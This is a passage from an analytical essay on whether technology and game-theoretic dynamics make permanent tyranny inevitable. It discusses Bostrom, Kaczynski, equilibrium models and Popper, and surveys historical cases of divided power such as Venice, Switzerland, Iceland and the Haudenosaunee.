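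That condition has three features. First, states cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems when countries' vital security interests are at stake. Third, people and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By "devastation" Bostrom means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

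He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What might prevent disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people bring it about | Nuclear bombs made from household materials | Extremely effective policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful states gain both the means and a strong incentive to cause devastation | Weapons that let whoever strikes first win safely | Global governance |
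| 2b | Huge numbers of people each gain by doing slight damage, which adds up | Global warming several times as severe as the real kind | Global governance, with ordinary law enforcement |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that even well-coordinated people overlook | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, and a way to stop less careful developers |

Bostrom finds milder remedies inadequate as general solutions. Giving up all new technology is unrealistic, and permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. Secrecy fails because information leaks or someone rediscovers it. The threat of punishment does not deter people who are willing to die.

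Reducing the number of would-be destroyers also helps less than it seems, because nobody knows how many of them a given black ball would require. Suppose the number is between one and 100,000, and is equally likely to fall in each of the five tenfold ranges between them. Halving the number of willing people would then prevent disaster in only about 6% of cases, because halving covers about 0.3 of a tenfold range (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3) out of five. Bostrom gives a similar figure of 5% or 10%.

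This leaves policing, which would have to be nearly perfect. If one person in a million would destroy a city given the chance, there are about 8,200 such people in the world. If police stopped 99% of them, the remaining 82 would still destroy a city each.

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" that might do better. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings as they arrive, and human officers review anything suspicious. If the yearly cost fell to about $140 per person, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of global output. He thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even to meet that ratio, the software would have to be very accurate. With one plotter per million people, it could wrongly flag only one innocent person in 10,000, a hundred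 times fewer than in Anastasopoulos and Lian's example.

Such a system would have to be worldwide. If a single person could start a pandemic that killed billions, one country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone. Strong global governance would be necessary to make every state comply and to stop states from attacking one another. Bostrom adds that governments might have to build the system in advance, because a blogger could publish the recipe with only hours or days of warning.

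Bostrom's argument depends on a hypothesis whose truth he regards as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says the hypothesis gives a reason to favour stronger surveillance and global governance, but he deliberately does not judge whether that reason outweighs the dangers. He warns that better social control could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government that adopted a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

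Even if Bostrom's hypothesis is true, societies would not have to choose between slavery and extinction. Devastation, as he defines it, could leave most people alive. The policing he envisions would suppress only acts that nearly everyone rejects, and he suggests designs in which several independent bodies must agree before the system can operate. People could still debate, vote and change their government under such a system, as long as nobody used it for other purposes. Bostrom acknowledges that someone might, a danger he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

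### The cure as the greater danger

Caplan warned against this kind of remedy in a 2008 post for Econlib, eleven years before Bostrom published the hypothesis. He wrote that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the rationale for a world government, which could then turn totalitarian. He thought the history of totalitarianism showed that people underrate moderation and inaction, because many governments that waged "total war" on poverty caused famine, while countries that did nothing about it frequently grew rich.

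By Caplan's estimates, uniting the world would raise the chance of a thousand-year totalitarian government from 0.1% to 25%. Unification would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of some equally bad catastrophe by about 25 percentage points over the same period. A disaster that killed 15% of humanity would be less bad than a thousand years of totalitarianism, so unification would have to cut that risk by more. However, the 25% covers unification by conquest as well as by treaty, and a union with narrow powers might be much safer. Doing nothing would also be a poor policy if someone discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass and a battery.

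A less drastic alternative is to change what a dangerous invention can do. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) describes "recipes for ruin", instructions that a person of ordinary education and means could follow to do catastrophic damage. He expects someone to discover such recipes eventually if present institutions continue, and sooner with highly advanced AI. But whether a recipe is ruinous depends partly on its surroundings. A germ that would kill most of one population may be harmless to an immune one. Long-range missiles would be less of a threat in a world that already had a working shield against them.

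How dangerous a technology is can therefore depend on which technologies came before it. Bostrom recommends speeding up protective technologies, such as air filters and systems that detect disease outbreaks, and slowing down dangerous ones. He points out that this makes sense even if every possible technology will eventually arrive, because timing still matters. He doubts that it is enough where attack keeps a lasting advantage over defence. Nielsen also accepts that there may be no defence against some recipes, in which case the only protection is to leave that branch of science alone, which would require people to give up something others might want to develop.

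### Does restraint always lose?

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician, argued that people cannot hold back in this way. He killed three people and injured 23 with mail bombs between 1978 and 1995. His violence does not determine whether his arguments are true, and philosophers have examined them on their merits.

In *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), the manifesto printed by the Washington Post, Kaczynski argued that a technical society must reshape people to fit its needs. Moen (2019) explains in *The Unabomber's Ethics* that Kaczynski thought this would happen through steps that each look harmless. Few people would refuse a genetic treatment for a hereditary disease, but a long series of such improvements could turn humans into engineered products. A society with intelligent machines might then alter its members until they no longer wanted power over their own lives.

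This is a plausible route to the contented subjects whom MacAskill describes. It is much weaker as a claim about what must happen, because people have often reshaped technology to suit themselves. Early factory owners in Britain made children work twelve hours a day or more, and Parliament passed laws limiting those hours while leaving the factories running. Moen adds that Kaczynski counts only technology's harms. Kaczynski is horrified by industrial pollution but thinks people without modern medicine can accept disease stoically.

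Kaczynski (2011), in *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself*, offers a more general argument. He imagines several small kingdoms in a forest. Those that clear the most land can feed more people and raise larger armies, so they conquer any kingdom that spares its trees. The forest disappears, the land fails and every kingdom collapses. He thinks selection likewise favours nations and companies that pursue short-term advantage, and that modern transport and communications now let them compete across the planet. He concludes that global disaster is almost certain eventually.

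Whether a kingdom gains a decisive advantage by clearing its forest depends on timing. If clearing makes it grow half a percentage point faster each year, it takes about 140 years to become twice as large as a neighbour that holds back, and it may run out of good land before then. Rivalry can also give a state reason to protect its forests. In 1669, Louis XIV's minister Colbert imposed strict controls on felling in French forests, partly because the navy needed mature oak for its warships.

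Kaczynski also denies that permanent total control is possible, let alone inevitable. He argues that if one power defeated all its rivals, its parts would start fighting one another because they would no longer have an outside enemy to unite them. New challengers would also evolve ways to escape its notice. He offers no proof of this and admits that his propositions rest on intuition and general observation.

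States have sometimes limited technologies that were useful to them, with mixed results:

| Technology | How states limited it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | A treaty of 1968, inspections, alliances and sanctions | Nine states have them; the world total has fallen from about 70,000 warheads to about 12,000 |
| Missile defences | A US–Soviet treaty of 1972 | The limits held for 30 years, until the United States withdrew |
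| Biological weapons | A worldwide convention of 1972 | The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran a huge programme |
| CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer | A worldwide protocol of 1987 | Countries have stopped nearly all production |
| Human cloning | Bans in many countries | No confirmed birth of a cloned person |
| Nuclear power | Strict regulation, and bans in some countries | Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while other countries are building more |

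Barnett and colleagues argue that restraint fails when a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage that nothing else provides, which would explain some of these cases. In their account, countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas, and cloning because it would take decades to give anyone an advantage. CFCs also fit, since industry found substitutes. As examples of failed restraint, Barnett and colleagues cite Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers defeated, and American limits on strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years. But in both cases one country was trying to keep a technology from others while using it itself, so these failures provide little evidence about what happens when rivals agree to hold back together.

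Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of restraint, because nothing else matches their power. Barnett and colleagues count them as a failure of restraint, since several countries built them and kept them. But only nine countries have them today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might by the 1970s. Germany, Japan and South Korea could have built them long ago. South Africa built six and dismantled them. None of these countries has lost its independence as a result, although some rely on American protection.

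The claim that restraint always loses is therefore false. However, restraint has been partial, and AI is harder to restrain than nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons earn no money, while almost any business can profit from AI. Inspectors can also find a uranium plant more easily than a copy of a computer program.

### When competition would decide the future

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were less healthy and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although no one had decided that humanity should farm.

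Three things could prevent such a future. A world government could forbid profitable but harmful practices. Independent states or groups could coordinate without one. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a society could ignore its rivals and live as it liked, as the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands did before farmers had ships that could reach them.

People can sometimes coordinate without a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, stopped overfishing by drawing lots for numbered fishing spots and moving along one spot each day. They needed no outside authority because they watched one another. States find coordination harder, partly because they hide their strengths and partly because nobody can force them to keep their promises. Assadi describes possible remedies, such as having each side deposit money that it forfeits if it cheats, or having rivals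 jointly build machines to enforce a treaty. But one side could secretly rig a jointly built machine. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write a warhead-inspection program that looked honest but secretly let one side cheat, and the winner succeeded.

If competition is bound to decide the future whenever all three safeguards are missing, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

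where each probability assumes that the earlier safeguards are absent. With chances of 70%, 70% and 60%, the result is at least 29%. Someone who wanted to use this argument to show that an evolutionary future is 95% certain would need to be about 98% sure that each safeguard will be missing. Assadi does not recommend any particular figures. He concludes that it would be a serious mistake to rule such a future out, which is far from saying that it must happen.

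People today seem to have more choice than this model suggests, although there is no world government and coordination is often weak. Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom may not last. Most societies are now rich enough to survive some inefficiency, but population growth could eventually use up the surplus. Technology also changes so fast that competition weeds out few inefficient customs, but it would weed out more if progress slowed.

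An evolutionary future need not be bad or include total control. A single permanent world regime would end competition between states, so the world cannot have both such a regime and that competition at once. Competition could still fill the world with rival tyrannies, but only if total control made a country stronger than its freer neighbours. The Soviet Union's record against the West suggests the opposite. That record would be a much weaker guide if machines did all the work, because a ruler could then crush his people's initiative without making his country poorer.

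## Does game theory predict a single outcome for societies?

Kaczynski's forest kingdoms cut down their trees because any kingdom that held back would be conquered. The fishers of Alanya were rivals too, but they ended their conflict over the best fishing spots by agreeing to take turns. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, can explain both outcomes. This makes it hard to use game theory to prove that total control is inevitable, because such a proof would have to rule out every other outcome.

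### Why repeated dealings allow many outcomes

The folk theorem applies to people who deal with one another repeatedly, with no known last round, and who care enough about the future. Almost any pattern of behaviour among them can be an equilibrium, as long as each person gets more than they could secure if everyone else treated them as badly as possible. People keep to the pattern because they expect others to punish them if they depart from it.

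Suppose a lord and a village produce 10 units of food a year when they cooperate. The villagers could get 4 by fleeing to the hills, and the lord could get 1 without them. The villagers' share could settle almost anywhere between 4 and 9. If both sides expect the villagers to get 5, neither gains by holding out for more. The same is true if they expect 8, and the theorem does not determine which share they will reach.

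The arrangements that can last include harsh ones, and technology can make even harsher ones possible. If drones closed off the hills and the villagers could secure only 1 unit, the lord might hold them to 2 indefinitely. The theorem also applies only while the two sides keep dealing with each other. A ruler who can, in a single move, take away everyone's power to retaliate has no reason to fear retaliation later.

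### A ruler and two groups

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) uses a game of this kind to explain why officials respect citizens' rights. A ruler can take 3 units from either of two groups, A and B. Each group then decides whether to challenge him. Each group that joins a challenge loses 1 unit, and the challenge succeeds only if both join.

If the ruler preys on A and the game is played only once, B will not help, because it would lose 1 unit and gain nothing. A expects this and gives in.

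If the game continues, B may be the next victim. Suppose that if B fails to help, both groups submit from then on, and the ruler preys on one of them at random each period. B then loses 1.5 units per period on average. Let d be the weight B gives to the next period compared with the present one, so that at d = 0.9 a loss of 10 units next period matters as much as a loss of 9 now. Helping pays if its cost is no more than the future losses it prevents:

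1 ≤ 1.5 × d / (1 − d), which means d ≥ 0.4

Anyone who cares even moderately about the future will therefore help. A ruler who expects both groups to resist leaves them alone, so mutual defence is an equilibrium. Submission is also an equilibrium, because a group that expects no help would lose 1 unit on a challenge that is sure to fail.

Weingast applied the theory to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. In the early 1680s the Crown attacked one political party, the Whigs, with the support of many in the other, the Tories. When James II turned on the Tories as well, leading men from both parties backed the invasion that removed him. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 then listed things a monarch must not do, such as raising taxes without Parliament's consent. Such a public list helps each group recognise an abuse and expect the other to recognise it too.

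Moving from submission to mutual defence is hard even when everyone would gain. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) notes that two decades of efforts to build the rule of law in poor countries and those in transition had largely failed.

Technology can make mutual defence harder to sustain. If better policing means a challenge brings a loss of 15 units instead of 1, B must give the next period a weight of at least about 0.91 to benefit from helping. Technology may also make a joint challenge less likely to succeed. The table shows the weight B needs, assuming both groups submit permanently after a failed challenge.

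| Chance that a joint challenge succeeds | Weight needed if a challenge costs 1 | Weight needed if a challenge costs 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 0% | No weight is enough | No weight is enough |

If the ruler can defeat even a joint challenge, the mutual-defence equilibrium disappears and only submission remains. Deterrence may fail before that, because a ruler who expects to win nine times in ten may decide that preying on a group is worth the risk. That several equilibria exist today is therefore a weak reply to the argument that automated force will remove the good ones. A better reply would have to show that a joint challenge could still succeed.

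A ruler can also break mutual defence without any new technology. If B is confident that the ruler will only ever prey on A, B has no selfish reason to help A, however much B cares about the future.

### Divide and conquer in the laboratory

Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, had students in the United States and Australia play a version of Weingast's game for money. The leader could take from one player and give part of the proceeds to the other as a bribe. When players met new partners each period and could not communicate, leaders took from at least one player 92.5% of the time in the later periods. The rate fell to 67.4% when the same three people stayed together for all 50 periods. When the two potential victims could also exchange private messages, it fell below 45%.

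Repetition alone did not help more because leaders also used it, remembering which bribed players had resisted and making them the next victims. When Cason and Mui shuffled the players' labels each period so that leaders could no longer tell who had resisted, joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8%.

Private messages worked mainly by revealing what the bribed player would do. Both players resisted between 48% and 70% of the time when both had said they would, but never more than 4% of the time when the bribed player had not said so. In a later experiment, Cason and Mui had groups instead of individuals make each decision and found the same rates of predation and resistance.

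The players risked a few dollars rather than prison, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often real populations would resist. But the experiments suggest that surveillance can protect a ruler even if challengers stand to lose no more than before. A government can use it to identify and punish people who help its victims, or to read private messages and stop people from learning whom to trust.

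### Which pattern wins in the long run?

One branch of game theory does select among equilibria. In 1993, Peyton Young and, separately, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob studied what happens when people occasionally make mistakes or try something new. Older methods tested a pattern by introducing one small group of dissenters to see whether everyone eventually returned to it. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) explains that a pattern can pass this test and still fall to a rare series of errors. A pattern is stochastically stable if the share of time a society spends in it stays above zero as the error rate shrinks towards zero.

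Suppose a society has two possible patterns of behavior, and each person independently errs in 1% of periods. The society leaves the first pattern only if five particular people err in the same period, and the second only if three particular people do. The chance of five such errors is 0.01^5, so leaving the first pattern takes about ten billion periods on average, or 27 million years if a period is a day. Leaving the second takes about a million periods, or 2,700 years. The society therefore spends about 10,000 times as long in the first pattern as in the second. At an error rate of 0.1%, the ratio rises to a million.

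This method can favour submission. In a group of 100 people who deal with one another in pairs, two people who defend each other's rights might get 4 units each, while someone who defends a partner who submits gets nothing, and anyone who submits gets 3. Defending is then the better choice only if more than three-quarters of the others also defend. About 76 people would have to err at once to turn a submissive group into one that defends its rights, but only about 25 to do the reverse. In the model of Kandori and his colleagues, submission therefore prevails in the long run, although everyone would be better off with mutual defence.

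*Long-run behavior of games with many players* explains that this model selects the "risk-dominant" choice, which is the better choice for someone who thinks others are equally likely to choose either option. In the example, that person would get an average of 2 units by defending and 3 by submitting.

A small change in how people learn can reverse the result. *Equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching of players* examines a model in which each person meets one random partner per period and then copies whichever choice did better on average. Two defenders who happen to meet get 4 units each, and everyone else copies them. With the payoffs above, submission wins in a group of four, but mutual defence wins in a group of twelve or more. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* describes another version in which only one person can change at a time. If the error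 rate stays fixed and the population is large enough, few people end up making the choice that is best for everyone.

Nobody knows which of these models best describes a real society. The long run may also be too far away to matter, since a pattern that needs 25 simultaneous errors to end could outlast the Sun. But real societies can change much faster because people's departures from a pattern are often connected. A famine or a lost war can drive thousands of people to disobey in the same week.

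All these models assume that errors can eventually move a society out of any pattern, so they would not apply to a regime that had made escape impossible.

### Must every society end in a state it cannot leave?

A determinist could argue that chance will eventually lead societies into an absorbing state, which they cannot leave. If a society has a 1% chance of entering one each century, its chance of avoiding one is 37% over 100 centuries, about 1 in 23,000 over 1,000 centuries, and zero if time is unlimited.

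This reasoning is valid if the risk never falls below some fixed minimum, but it fails if the risk keeps halving. A regime whose hazard rate keeps halving may never end for the same reason.

Even when the argument works, it does not say which state the society will enter. Secure freedom could be absorbing too, if a society found a way to protect its people's power to change their government against every threat. If t is the chance per century of entering permanent tyranny and f is the chance of reaching secure freedom, the chance that the society ends in tyranny is

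t / (t + f)

If a society has a 1% chance each century of falling into permanent tyranny and a 3% chance of reaching permanent freedom, it is certain to end in one or the other, but the chance of tyranny is only 25%. Adding a 1% chance of extinction each century makes the final chances 20% for tyranny, 20% for extinction and 60% for freedom. To show that tyranny or extinction is inevitable, a determinist has to show that the chance of reaching permanent freedom is zero.

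There is a serious argument that game theory predicts a single outcome, permanent tyranny. Free people can vote away their freedom or fail to defend it, while a tyrant can deliberately close every way out. If free societies always keep some small risk of becoming a permanent tyranny, they will eventually become one. But at a constant risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, freedom would last a million years on average.

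The argument also requires a tyranny that can never end, which is a much stronger condition than lasting a long time. Suppose a free society has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a tyranny each century, and a tyranny has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming free. In the long run, the society will be free about 91% of the time. The AI-enforced constitutions that MacAskill describes might make it very unlikely that a free society becomes a tyranny, but they could also make the reverse very unlikely.

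### The iron law of oligarchy

The sociologist Robert Michels thought that groups that govern themselves end up ruled by a few of their own members. In *Political Parties* (1911), he studied Europe's socialist parties, especially Germany's Social Democrats, because their belief in equality should have made them the least likely to end up this way. He found that a small group ran them anyway, and concluded that "who says organization, says oligarchy".

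He argues that thousands of members cannot settle every question in a meeting, so they hand the work to full-time officials. The officials become expert in running the organisation and control its money, newspapers and appointments. Most members are too busy to check what the officials do, and many are grateful to them. The officials come to depend on their positions and become cautious about anything that might threaten the organisation. Any newcomers who replace them soon behave in much the same way.

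*Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, studied an exception to Michels's law of oligarchy. The International Typographical Union, an American printers' union, had two internal parties that competed in regular elections, and members often voted their leaders out. The printers had unusual advantages, such as a strong social life outside the union's official structure, which gave the leaders' opponents a place to organise. Lipset and his co-authors considered the union a rare case, so their book supports Michels's view that organisations tend towards oligarchy but contradicts his claim that this is a law.

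Oligarchy within organisations also does not prevent competition between them. Two parties, each run by a few leaders, can still give voters a way to remove a government. Michels compared democratic movements to waves that keep breaking on the same shoal and are always renewed. His theory therefore predicts that the struggle will recur rather than end permanently.

### The narrow corridor

According to MIT News, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that liberal democracies exist between lawlessness and authoritarian rule. People need a state to protect them from one another, but they must also be strong enough to control it.

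In *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2023) model this idea mathematically. Elites build the state's capacity to tax, administer and coerce, while citizens build their capacity to organise. Both kinds of capacity make the country more productive, but each side can also use its own to compete for power. Capacity is harder to build at first and easier once a side has enough of it, so a side that falls far behind tends to stay there.

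The model has three long-run outcomes, depending on the initial balance of power between the elite and society. A much stronger elite leads to a despotic state, such as early modern Prussia, and a much stronger society leads to a weak state that can do little, such as Montenegro. If the two start out fairly evenly matched, each keeps building capacity to keep up with the other, and the result is an inclusive state, such as Switzerland. Inclusive states end up with more capacity than despotic ones because an elite that already dominates has less reason to invest in it.

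The same change can therefore have opposite effects in different countries. As an invented example, suppose a country becomes inclusive if neither the state nor society is more than one and a half times as strong as the other. In one country, the state has a strength of 2 and society a strength of 4. A new surveillance system adds 3 to the state's strength, which makes them 5 and 4, and the country becomes inclusive. In another country that starts at 5 and 4, the same system makes them 8 and 4 and pushes the country into despotism.

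The model predicts that the longer a society spends on the path to despotism, the harder it is for it to become inclusive. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore doubt that growing richer will lead China smoothly to democracy. The same prediction is a reason to worry about surveillance that arrives before citizens have organised. But the model does not predict despotism for every country, because countries with different starting points have different outcomes.

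Catalyst's *Book Review* objects that voters may not have the incentives to keep an increasingly powerful state under control, and that the book defines state capacity loosely. The loose definition makes it hard to tell in advance whether a country is inside the corridor. Automation could also close the corridor, which stays open because society can build up its strength to match the state's. Citizens may be unable to do that if automation leaves them unable to strike or disobey effectively. The theory would still allow three outcomes, but a country whose people had lost most of their power could reach only one.

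### Popper's case against predicting history

The philosopher Karl Popper rejected all attempts to find laws that fix the course of history. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow, because anyone who could predict a future discovery in full would already have made it.
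3. Nobody can therefore scientifically predict the future course of history.

In 1930, nobody could have worked out how nuclear weapons would affect politics, because nobody knew that a neutron could start a chain reaction in uranium. Forecasts of permanent control have the same problem, since someone may discover a new way to resist or enforce that control.

Popper also distinguished laws from trends. A law holds whenever its conditions are met, while a trend can stop when conditions change. Human history has happened only once, so nobody can test a supposed law of its development on other cases. He compared this to watching a single caterpillar grow, which would not help us predict that it would become a butterfly. States have gained much more power to watch people over the past century, but that does not mean they will keep gaining it.

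The argument has limits, some of which Popper accepted. He allowed predictions of the form "if these conditions hold, this will follow", and much of the case for lock-in relies on such predictions. People can also predict an outcome without predicting the knowledge behind it. A beginner who plays chess against a strong computer can be almost certain of losing without foreseeing any of its moves. An economist might predict that workers will lose bargaining power if machines can do every job more cheaply, without knowing how the machines will work.

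Popper's reasoning applies equally to optimists. If nobody can predict new knowledge, nobody can be sure that free societies will always find an answer to new methods of control. His first premise might also stop being true. If a regime controlled the whole world and halted research, as in the most drastic remedy for drift that Finnveden and his co-authors discuss, it would remove the main source of surprise in history, and its future would be much easier to predict than ours.

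## Have societies kept power divided for centuries?

Venice, the Swiss cantons and a number of villages kept power divided for about five centuries or more, although most of them gave a say to only part of the population. Power is divided when no person or body can rule without the consent of others who can refuse. Pessimists expect this arrangement to collapse sooner or later into rule by one person. Game theory can show only that it is able to last, so evidence that it has lasted must come from history.

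| Society | Period of divided power | Who had little or no say | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venice | 1172–1797 | Commoners, and subjects on the mainland and overseas | Napoleon threatened to attack |
| Swiss Confederation | 1291–1798 | Subject territories, most country people under the cities, women | French invasion |
| Swiss federal state | 1848–today | Women, until 1971 | It continues |
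| Iceland | About 930–1262 | Women, slaves, poor farmers and labourers | A few families took control, then the king of Norway |
| Haudenosaunee Confederacy | Founded between 1142 and 1600; united until 1777 | Captives and dependent peoples | It split during the American Revolution, but its council still meets |
| Törbel's pastures | At least 500 years | Outsiders, even those who bought land in the village | Villagers still ran them in the late twentieth century |
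| Valencia's canals | 1435 or earlier–today | People without irrigated land | The farmers' court still meets |

### Venice

Venice's head of state, the doge, held office for life. Early doges tended to hand power to their relatives, but this ended in 1032. In 1172 the Venetians set up a parliament, the Great Council, which became the source of all political authority. Puga and Trefler, in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, trace both changes to long-distance trade, which made many merchants rich enough to demand a say in government. Even poor merchants could join this trade, because a contract called the *colleganza* let them use an investor's money and share the profit.

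From 1268 the Council chose the doge by alternating between lots and votes. It picked 30 of its members by lot, and then 9 of those 30. The nine elected 40 men, each of whom needed seven of the nine votes. Lots reduced the 40 to 12, who elected 25. Lots reduced the 25 to 9, who elected 45. Lots reduced the 45 to 11, who elected the final 41. A candidate needed 25 of their votes to become doge. No group could contain two members of the same family.

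The procedure looks absurdly complicated, but it gave minorities real influence. Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, analysed a simplified contest between two factions whose members always vote together. The first group of nine matters most. If neither faction has seven of its members, they have to bargain. When a faction has f of the Council's n members, and both factions are reasonably large, the chance of this is

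P = Σ C(f, i) × C(n − f, 9 − i) / C(n, 9), summed over i = 3, 4, 5 and 6

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. The Council had 480 members in 1268, so a faction of 160 had about a 62% chance of forcing its opponents to bargain. It also had about a 23% chance of electing its own candidate, whereas it would have had no chance in a simple majority vote. Doges were usually old when they took office and served a median of six years, so a losing faction could expect another chance fairly soon. The lots also made bribery harder, since nobody knew in advance who would sit in the final group.

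The elected doge of Venice had less power than his title suggests. He had to pay some state expenses himself, and he could not open official letters without his councillors. In 1355 Doge Marino Faliero plotted to make himself sole ruler, and a committee of nobles had him beheaded.

The same nobles shut nearly everyone else out of politics by making membership of the Great Council hereditary between 1297 and 1323. Puga and Trefler examined records of 8,178 men elected to the Council between 1261 and 1296 and found that newcomers had been taking seats from the richest families. Those families admitted some of the newcomers, then closed the Council to others and reserved the most profitable trade for its members. Mowbray and Gollmann report that 70 of the 75 doges elected under the rules of 1268 came from families that already sat on the Council in 1297. From 1310 a secret service helped protect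 the ruling families.

Venice therefore became an oligarchy that never turned into a dictatorship. In 1797, with Napoleon's army threatening the city, the Great Council voted to end the republic. Napoleon then traded Venice to Austria.

### The Swiss Confederation

The Swiss Confederation began as an alliance of mountain communities against outside lords. Swiss tradition dates it to a pact of 1291 between Uri, Schwyz and Unterwalden. By 1513 the Confederation had 13 members, called cantons. It had no head of state, standing army or common executive. Cantons sent delegates to an assembly, the Diet, with instructions on how to vote, and most important decisions needed the consent of every canton.

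Swiss men served as militia and kept their own weapons. They defeated Habsburg armies at Morgarten in 1315 and Sempach in 1386, which made it dangerous for any lord, foreign or Swiss, to try to rule them by force. But the cantons also conquered Aargau in 1415 and Thurgau in 1460 and governed both as subject territories. A few families dominated cities such as Bern and Lucerne, and when peasants under the cities' rule rebelled in 1653, the authorities crushed the revolt and executed its leaders.

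France invaded Switzerland in 1798 and replaced the Confederation with a centralised republic. The new state depended on French troops. When they left in 1802, armed opponents quickly overthrew its government, and the following year Napoleon restored the cantons.

In 1847 an alliance of seven Catholic cantons lost a civil war against the other Swiss cantons, in which about a hundred people died. The constitution of 1848 still left the cantons considerable power, though the victors could have imposed a strong central government. It also divided power within the federal government. Laws need the approval of two chambers, one representing the population and the other the cantons. A council of seven runs the government, and its members take turns as president for a year. Changes to the constitution require a majority of voters and of cantons. Since 1874, citizens have also been able to force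 a national vote on a new law by collecting enough signatures.

These arrangements survived a serious test in the twentieth century. In August 1939, with war about to begin, parliament gave the seven-member council sweeping powers to rule by decree. The council was slow to give them up after the war, so citizens forced a vote to end emergency rule and narrowly won it in 1949, after ten years of such rule.

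### Iceland's chieftains

Norse settlers in Iceland founded a national assembly, the Althing, in about 930. The country had no king, army or police. The holders of some 39 chieftaincies shared power, making laws and appointing judges at the Althing each summer. A court could outlaw someone, but whoever had brought the case had to carry out the sentence with the help of friends and a chieftain.

A farmer had to follow a chieftain, but he could choose which one and switch once a year. Chieftains therefore competed for followers, whose support they needed in lawsuits and feuds. Only householders with enough property took part in this system, and a count from about 1100 found roughly 4,500 of them.

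The system failed from within as a few families gradually collected most of the chieftaincies, which were private property that people could inherit, buy or give away. A church tax introduced in about 1097 probably helped them, because chieftains who owned churches kept much of the money. Once one family held every chieftaincy in a district, a discontented farmer had no rival chieftain nearby to turn to.

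By about 1220, five or six families controlled most of Iceland. Over the next four decades they fought each other for supremacy, sometimes in battles of more than a thousand men. King Haakon IV of Norway recruited several of the leading chieftains as his followers, and between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders agreed to obey him and pay him taxes.

Iceland did not become a sovereign state again until 1918. Its loss of self-government was not permanent, but it lasted far longer than any totalitarian regime has.

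### The Haudenosaunee Confederacy

The Haudenosaunee, whom Europeans called the Iroquois, formed a league of five nations in what is now New York State: the Mohawk, Oneida, Onondaga, Cayuga and Seneca. The Tuscarora joined in 1722. According to oral tradition, a leader known as the Peacemaker persuaded the nations to stop fighting one another. Scholars' estimates of the league's founding range from 1142 to about 1600, so it was between about 180 and 630 years old when it split.

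Fifty chiefs sat on the Grand Council of the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) Confederacy. The nations had unequal numbers of seats, but none could control the council because it decided by consensus. Women known as clan mothers chose the chiefs and could remove one who ignored their warnings. Chiefs had no police to enforce their decisions, so they had to persuade people, and a nation that disagreed could often act independently.

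The league kept peace among its members much better than with its neighbours. Haudenosaunee warriors destroyed the Wendat (Huron) confederacy in 1649 and took many captives, adopting some and killing or exploiting others. In 1768 Haudenosaunee leaders sold the British a large area where the Shawnee and other nations hunted.

Consensus had protected each Haudenosaunee nation from domination by the others for generations, but it left the league without a common policy when the Grand Council could not agree on which side to support in the American Revolution. Many Oneida and Tuscarora helped the Americans, while most of the others fought for Britain. The council put out its ceremonial fire in 1777, and an American army burned more than 40 Haudenosaunee towns two years later. The council survived, although Canada imposed an elected council on the country's largest Haudenosaunee community in 1924.

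### Village commons and water courts

Some of the longest records of shared power come from villages that manage pastures, forests or water together. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that many communities had avoided ruining such resources by making and enforcing their own rules. Economists once expected people to ruin them, because each user gains by taking more while everyone bears the damage, and usually recommended private ownership or state control.

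Törbel, a village of about 600 people in the Swiss Alps, has land documents dating back to 1224. In 1483 its residents signed articles to regulate their shared pastures and forests. A rule of 1517 allowed each citizen to send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed through the winter. This was easy to enforce, since the village had to count the cows anyway to divide the summer's cheese. The official in charge kept half of any fine, which gave him a reason to look for offenders. To share out timber, households cut marked trees together, piled the logs into roughly equal stacks and drew lots for them. Haller and his co-authors show that similar organisations have managed pastures and forests across Switzerland for centuries.

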